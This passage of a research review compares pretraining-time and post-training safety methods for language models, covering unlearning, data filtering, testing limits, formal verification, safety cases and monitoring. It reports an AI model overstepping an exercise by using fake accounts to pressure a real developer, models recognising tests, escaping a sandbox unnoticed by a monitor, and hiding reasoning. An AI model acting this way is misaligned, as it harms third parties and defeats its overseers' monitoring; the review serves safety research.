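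Open-weight models need durability most, because the developer can't repair them after release. How much safety pretraining helps depends on who fine-tunes them. Someone who adapts a model for an honest purpose without testing its safety would be much better off starting with SafeLM than with SmolLM2. Safety pretraining gives much less protection against someone who trains on harmful data to remove the safeguards. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that hostile fine-tuning raised SafeLM's attack success rate above 75%. Shang and colleagues used a milder mixture, with 20% harmful examples, and SafeLM's rate was 23%. With 40% harmful examples, it was 41%. The student model that had learned from SafeLM did worse, and with 20% or more harmful examples it was no safer than a model with ordinary safety training.

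Training a model on a small set of harmful examples mostly makes it comply with harmful requests using abilities it already has, because such a small set can't teach it much chemistry or programming.

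## Can dangerous knowledge be removed once it is learned?

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gains much less if the model never learned the dangerous subject. Developers can use data filtering, which removes the relevant documents from the training text, or unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Unlearning is far more convenient because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but the knowledge tends to come back.

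### How unlearning works and why it fails

Most unlearning methods train on two sets of documents at once, one on the subject to forget and one on subjects to keep. They differ mainly in what they do with the first set. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training adjustment, making the correct next token less probable. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, are pushed in a random direction when the text is about the subject to forget.

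*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that unlearning methods can produce excellent test scores without removing the knowledge. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. This is a best case for unlearning, since developers don't normally have a model to copy that never learned the unwanted knowledge. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because the copying had suppressed its Korean without removing it from the weights.

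Even training on something else can revive suppressed knowledge. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied models that predict chess moves. Some had learned how to respond to check and then unlearned it, while others had never been trained to predict those responses. Both groups started out equally poor at responding to check, but the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire the skill as the others needed to recover it. Further training on positions without check restored most of the skill within 12 steps in models that had unlearned it by gradient ascent, but hardly changed the never-trained models.

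### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggested a middle route of unlearning first, then distilling the unlearned model into a new network. The new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that the unlearned model still holds but suppresses.

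Distillation made all three unlearning methods more durable, in some cases nearly as durable as filtering. It helped less when the initial unlearning was poor. In a test of unlearning multiplication and division, RMU also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and its distilled copy was less resistant to relearning.

Starting from random weights means paying for most of the training again. The team therefore developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

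new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the model then takes more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing.

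That is a small saving for a method meant to avoid retraining. UNDO's larger benefit is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires checking every document. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could also unlearn the large model first, at little extra cost. But the language experiments used models with only 100 million weights.

### Deep Ignorance

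The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted models that had little knowledge of biological threats but were otherwise normal.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier that assesses what each document is about, so an ordinary biology lesson that mentions pathogens can stay. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed for training.

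The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For one filtered model, they used only the word list to filter all the training data, which removed 8–9% of documents. For the other, they used the word list on the pretraining data and the full two-stage filter on the midtraining data, which removed about 5% of the midtraining documents.

The researchers measured what the models knew with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which asks about related but less dangerous science. A model can score 46% on its multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss on tests of general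 knowledge, common sense and reading.

They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal processing of harmful text, much as RMU does. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

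Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data answered questions about a paper well when the prompt included its abstract. Circuit breaking made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods work well together. But no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text in the prompt.

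O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model gives them little extra help. They see an advantage for closed models, because a company could filter the training data and give trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 300 million tokens that the models resisted are only about 0.055% of what they were trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about $50 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the data to be the harder part, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

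For some subjects, however, the missing data is publicly available. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of language, leaving out viral proteins and their close relatives. As intended, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and training on them restored nearly all the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. The protection from filtering therefore depends heavily on how hard the missing data is to obtain.

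Another way to make removed knowledge harder for an attacker to restore is to train the model to be worse at predicting the removed documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text an attacker then needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

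| Method | 113 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, the attack needed 20 times as many tokens after gradient ascent during pretraining as after filtering alone, but only about 1.5 times as many when unlearning was done afterwards. This is some of the best evidence for acting early, though it wasn't essential to act from the very beginning. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made the model somewhat more resistant, but in the largest model tested this way it also did more damage to general biology knowledge. Even an attack using 2.09 million tokens needs only about 0.01%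 as many tokens as the model's pretraining.

### Deciding what to filter

Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, then pretrained a medium-sized model from scratch (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. However, even the unfiltered model was not far above chance, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

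They also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still filter poorly. A large model following written instructions was the most accurate of the six methods they considered in preliminary tests. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model answered the harmful questions slightly more accurately than one trained without filtering. The preliminary tests had used machine-written documents, which may have differed too much from real web pages.

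Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it flagged was target material, so it removed over 8% of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed less harmless text by filtering individual tokens. If an article about hydroponic farming has one sentence on food poisoning, their filter can hide that sentence and keep the rest.

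Rathi and Radford also used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing. When asked about medicine, the token-filtered models often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models.

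### Modules that can be switched off

Filtering the training data withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, but few companies could afford to. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject.

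The training depends on the kind of text:

- On virology text, the model makes its predictions using both the general weights and the virology module. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- On general text, the general weights always learn. Now and then a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so that general ability doesn't come to depend on whether a module is present.

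Knowledge of virology collects mostly in its own module during training, and the operator can delete that module for ordinary users and keep it for a trusted laboratory. Because each module can be kept or deleted separately, one training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model.

The team first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic and compared it with five models trained on separately filtered data. Each score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same performance. With the module for stories about aliens switched on, GRAM scored 0.99, as did the model trained on those stories. On a topic that both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because predicting any story depends largely on knowing ordinary English.

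The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again closely matched five filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. The team then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. The fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt unlearning had suppressed, but GRAM and filtering resisted it well. This attack was much smaller than O'Brien's, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

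GRAM had its biggest advantage over filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through as general text, and the whole model learns from it. GRAM instead switches on every module when it trains on unlabelled text. The researchers think a module already specialised in virology then absorbs most of the knowledge in such text. GRAM removed considerably more knowledge of the forgotten subjects, scoring 0.60 on them compared with 0.85 for filtering.

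Across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM continued to match filtering, and models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models as size increased. Roland and colleagues note, however, that even with the module removed, the larger models still knew more virology in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says the company may never use it. Nobody has tried GRAM at the scale of a leading commercial model, and it would complicate an already difficult training process. It is unclear whether the separation would survive post-training. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled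 with ordinary science that no method can separate the two.

### Why knowledge and propensities differ

The success of *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with Maini's finding that a model trained only on safe text was easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues examined several of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning, and that a prompt containing a series of examples could get past their safeguards.

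O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. The details of modifying a virus appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has not seen them can't easily make them up. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so removing the worst examples leaves the model able to do either. Maini and colleagues suggested that the model may even need such examples.

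Rathi and Radford's experiments with refusals fit this explanation. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models with medical tokens removed from their training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. Models with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of words that are common in the training data, so it gives no such signal.

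The distinction is still a hypothesis, based on comparing experiments with different models, filters and attacks, and it has exceptions on both sides. Tice and colleagues made their base model less likely to choose misaligned actions by filtering out discussion of AI, although adding good examples worked much better. In *Beyond Safe Data*, which used an invented world of drugs, models recovered harmful facts by reversing harmless ones. If the hypothesis is broadly right, pretraining is the best place to limit what a model knows, but not clearly the best place to shape how it behaves.

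### Could a better model work out what is missing?

Filtering would be a weak long-term defence if more capable models could infer the missing knowledge from everything else they learn. Marosi and Antal tested this by training chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. They then tested the models on pairs of positions with check. Both positions in a pair offered the same two moves, but a different one was legal in each. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs, and one about 17 times larger did so for 78%. Models trained on ordinary games did so for 93–97%. The models trained without checks had learned much of the rule from the way pieces move in positions without check, and the larger one had learned more of it.

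Chess has a few strict rules that apply everywhere, so it may be an unusually easy case. Much of biology consists of separate facts that someone had to discover by experiment. The protein models, for example, seemed to need data from a family of viruses to predict that family well.

A better model may also need less training to catch up once it gets the missing data. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same stage. When they restored the text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In another experiment, they withheld training on the capitals of countries. Models did not reach the target in the time allowed when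 this training was restored early on, but needed 1–2% of the usual amount when it was restored at the last checkpoint.

This is consistent with the finding that filtering has more effect on larger models, because a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one as both improve and still need less data to catch up. In the protein experiments, however, larger models needed more data to catch up. They learned faster from the missing sequences but had much more to recover. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain part of the disagreement.

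Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could eventually reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. The largest language models in these experiments whose size is published have about 7 billion weights, so the results can't rule this out for leading commercial models.

A low score on a withheld subject doesn't rule out that the model could learn it quickly. Marosi and Antal trained a model on chemical formulas written as text, but never on the digit that marks where a ring of atoms closes. The model gave that digit a probability of 0.04% in the places where it belonged. After two steps of training with the digits restored, the probability was 36%.

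## What evidence would justify relying on either approach?

Whether developers add safety during pretraining or afterwards, they judge the result almost entirely by tests. A test score records how a model responded to one set of inputs. Anyone who relies on the model also needs to know how it will respond to other inputs, including ones that attackers will invent later.

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A developer therefore has to state exactly what the system will do, and when. Evidence could support a claim such as "this model helps with fewer than one in a thousand requests for nerve-agent instructions", whereas "this model is safe" is too vague to check. Simple arithmetic shows how much testing the more specific claim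 would take.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently from the same mix that users will send. The chance that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean result would be surprising for a model that fails this often, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. The number of tests needed is:

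(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

To support the claim about one in a thousand requests, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. A claim about one in a million requires 3 million tests without a failure, which a large company could run if a program graded the answers. But the program also makes mistakes, and one that misses a certain kind of harmful answer will miss it every time.

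For the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) without a failure. Strictly, any change to the software would mean starting again. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also reject reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which a team finds faults.

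They also reject the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority's output. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But checking that the failures are independent takes as much testing as checking the pair directly. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

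Developers who put several safeguards around a language model can't assume that the safeguards fail independently. If the model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 1%, the two together let through one in 10,000 only if the requests the model complies with are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. A cleverly disguised request may well get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by considering what a period without failures implies about future reliability. If an observer knows only that a system has run without failure for a time t, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time s is roughly t / (t + s). After a year without failure, the system has about a 99.7% chance of lasting another day without one, but only about a 1% chance of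 lasting another century. They add that critical requirements are more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate than beyond what they can build.

Regulators therefore ask aircraft makers for evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked the software, rather than asking them to prove the billion-hour figure by testing. A low defect count can't replace that evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a standard for critical software omits guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as defect detection rates, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

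### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The formula assumes that test requests resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Neither assumption is reliable for language models.

A developer can truthfully report that a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests while an attacker succeeds every time, because attackers look for the requests on which it fails. If one in a million random variations of a request gets past a safeguard, someone who tries 3 million variations has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. Search programs need far fewer attempts than random guessing.

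Extra tests don't help much with the second assumption either. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If, pessimistically, a model behaves well whenever it has this thought, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves without it, and the limit that the tests support would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%. The real loss of evidence may be much smaller, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it, but the scores don't show how large the loss is.

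AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI recreated the situation, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. More simulated runs can't settle the disagreement if the newer models can tell that the runs are simulated.

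### Networks trained for proof

A proof avoids these problems because it covers every input of a stated kind, no matter who chooses it. SPARK's tools can produce such a proof because the programmer has written down what the code should do. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is feasible only for systems designed to suit it. Research on image classifiers directly tests whether this holds for neural networks.

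An attacker can often make an image classifier label a cat as a truck by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers try to prove that no such change exists for a given image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale of 256 levels. If each value may move by up to two levels in either direction, one image has about 10²¹⁴⁷ variants, which is too many to test.

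The simplest kind of proof, interval bound propagation, works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.2. Its result must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. A program passes such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "cat" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the network will label every variant of the picture "cat".

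The ranges are always valid but often far too wide. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation gives a range of −0.7 to 0.7. Over many layers the extra width builds up until the final ranges overlap and prove nothing. More precise verifiers split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, but the number of cases can double with each neuron.

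Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A network with no special training usually has low certified accuracy, because an attack can change its answer on most images. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, makes it more resistant to attack but not necessarily easier to verify. In 2021 Shiqi Wang and colleagues applied a leading verifier, β-CROWN, to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. With changes of up to two levels, 65% of the test images withstood attack, but the verifier could prove only 46.5% safe. Nobody knew whether the 18.5% that withstood attack without being proved safe were in fact safe, or whether a stronger attack would have succeeded.

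Networks trained to be verifiable reach higher certified accuracy. During training, the developers compute the ranges and penalise the network when those ranges allow a wrong label, which favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. In results published in 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues combined this penalty with ordinary adversarial training and reached a certified accuracy of about 64% for changes of the same size. The gain of 17 points is only a rough guide, because the networks and image samples differ from Wang's, but it supports Johnson and Butler.

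However, this safety comes with a large loss of accuracy. De Palma's networks labelled only about 80% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier manages more than 95%. When the permitted change grew from two levels to eight, accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 54%, with about 35% certified.

### A certificate for an existing classifier

Randomized smoothing gives a different result for the built-in approach. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to obtain a certificate without looking inside the network. Their system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label.

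If the picture moves slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds still largely overlap. A label that won by a wide margin in the first cloud must therefore still win in the second. The exact guarantee is that the label cannot change as long as the picture moves by less than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the winning label, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p₂ is set to 1 − p₁, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

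Suppose σ is 0.5, colour values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat". By the 3/p rule, we can be 95% confident that the other labels together have a probability below 0.3%. So p₁ is at least 0.997, Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, and R is about 1.37.

The assumptions behind the testing calculation hold here because the noise is part of the system. The tester knows the noise's exact distribution, and an attacker can change the picture but not the noise.

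Ordinary classifiers handle noisy pictures badly, so Cohen's team trained theirs on noisy pictures. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a noise-removing network in front of an already trained classifier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues improved on this in 2022 by combining two models that anyone could download, an image generator that removes noise and a standard classifier, without retraining either. On ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 kinds of object, they certified 71% accuracy for changes up to a distance of 0.5. The best earlier result, even counting classifiers trained specially for the purpose, was 14 percentage points lower.

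This retrofit has a mathematical guarantee, and it outperformed systems designed to provide one. It benefited from progress in general-purpose models that was unrelated to certification. However, it is slow, because certifying a single input can require running the classifier on tens of thousands of noisy copies. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system as a whole, so it doesn't apply when someone uses the classifier without the noise.

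### How little these proofs cover

The distance in the formula is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a distance of 1.37 permits a change of about nine tenths of one brightness level in every value. The certificate does not cover a cat seen from behind, a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. It also does not establish that the label is right, because a classifier can provably give the same wrong label to every picture within that distance.

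In language, a small change is hard to define, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues found one workable case, attacks that add a string of meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. Their system, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches the attack whenever it would have caught the plain request, which it did more than 90% of the time. Erase-and-check also works as a retrofit, but an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing the request.

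Engineers can prove more useful things about a learned system when it has few inputs and a precise job. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as distance, speed and angle, so the team could state precisely what it should advise when, for example, another aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved several such properties and found counterexamples to others. Nobody has stated "does not help someone build a weapon" in terms of a chatbot's tokens, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to similar proofs than the chatbot's billions of weights.

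### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to decide what evidence to accept for learned components without such a specification for every pixel. Its guidance, updated in 2024, relies on learning assurance, a set of planned steps meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component will work on data it was not trained on. In November 2025, EASA followed with a formal proposal for consultation, limited to systems that assist people or work alongside them.

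For example, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The developer of such a network first defines the operating domain, such as the types of runway, distances, light and weather. The developer then writes requirements for the component, such as how many pixels off a runway corner may be. Next, the developer must show that the training data cover the whole domain in suitable proportions and are labeled correctly, and must keep a separate test set that the training team never uses.

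After training, the developer checks the model's accuracy across the domain and its stability under small changes, using methods like those for image classifiers. Converting the model to run on aircraft hardware can alter its behaviour, so the developer then checks the converted model too. The rest of the aircraft's system must also detect when the camera's images fall outside the domain, for example when they show snow and the data contained none.

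A general pretrained model would fail near the beginning of this process. Its operating domain is anything that anyone might type. Its developers gathered most of the training text because it was available, rather than to meet a list of requirements. Outsiders can't examine the data for most commercial models. Olmo 3's data are public, but nobody can check trillions of tokens for completeness without knowing what a complete set would contain.

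A narrower use is more promising, such as having a language model sort an airline's maintenance notes into 30 categories. A team could define that domain, collect fresh test notes and have ordinary software reject any output that isn't one of the categories. The assurance would cover the sorting function, with the pretrained model as one of its parts. The regulator would have little reason to care whether the model acquired its safe behaviour early or late, because the evidence would come from the restricted task, the new data and the surrounding software.

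### The arguments developers make now

For general models, developers have turned to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Other industries have used them for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI had introduced the practice, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

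The argument in Anthropic's risk report has a similar form. Much of it depends on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning that they could not easily plan or act against the company without leaving signs. If that is true, the absence of such signs is good evidence of safety. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe by a reversible route, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and respond.

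The weak point is again the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 45% chance of escaping notice, five independent attempts would all escape notice less than 2% of the time. But a model that finds one method the monitor misses can use it for all five.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mostly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think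 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This matters for both pretraining and post-training, because a conclusion that depends on models' limited ability stops holding as they improve. The review was light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

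METR had much more access for a second assessment, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time the public can't follow the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Sceptics can check a SPARK proof by rerunning the tools, but here they have to trust METR's judgment.

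Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of verifying safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she explains that companies' claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

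Doubts about the argument also limit a safety case, just as doubts about the equations limit a proof about a power grid. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered an expert who believes with probability 1 − x that a system's chance of failure is below y. In the worst case, the overall chance of failure is x + y − xy. To support a one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the expert would need to be more than 99.99% sure of the argument, and nobody claims that much confidence in a safety case about a language model.

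### Monitoring is getting harder

Since developers can't rule out bad behaviour in advance, they rely on noticing it when it happens. They usually have a second AI model check the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In a report for AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

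Models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

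In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

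These results show what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often models hide their actions in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to disguise. But the findings are directly relevant to the main premise of Anthropic's argument, that a model couldn't do much harm without leaving signs.

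Monitoring can also fail for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, highlights that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

### Does safety pretraining offer different evidence?

Advocates of safety pretraining have mostly reported better scores on the kinds of tests post-training researchers use. Maini's 8.4% and Tice's 9% are failure rates, with the usual limits of such measures, and neither experiment included a specification or a proof.

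Only pretraining can offer a record of what the model never read as evidence of safety. A model can't make this record look better by recognising a test, because the record doesn't come from its behaviour. An auditor can also sample the training text under the conditions the 3/p rule requires. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents contain nothing about making pathogens more dangerous, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of all the documents do. In a collection of 400 million documents, that could still be up to 400,000, so the auditor would need a far larger sample, and a reliable way to recognise the material, to set a useful limit. The model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what it did read, as the chess models did.

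The order of training can also be informative. In Lu's experiment, the copies looked alike in tests, but someone who knew which text each had trained on last could have predicted which would lose more of its refusals. The effect faded as the amount of earlier training grew.

Sam's experiments suggest a third possibility, closer to what Johnson and Butler had in mind, that early training might support the monitoring developers now depend on by making a model's internal workings easier to read. Using warning tokens from the start made harmful text easier to detect inside the network. But the experiments tested sorting passages of text, which is much easier than catching an agent that is trying to hide what it does.

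## Which software lessons hold for learned systems, and what each route costs

Developers of language models can't practise correctness by construction as Praxis did, because nobody writes the weights. The method's principles may still be useful where the reasons behind them also apply to a trained network.

| Principle | Reason in software | Nearest counterpart in training | Does the reason hold? |
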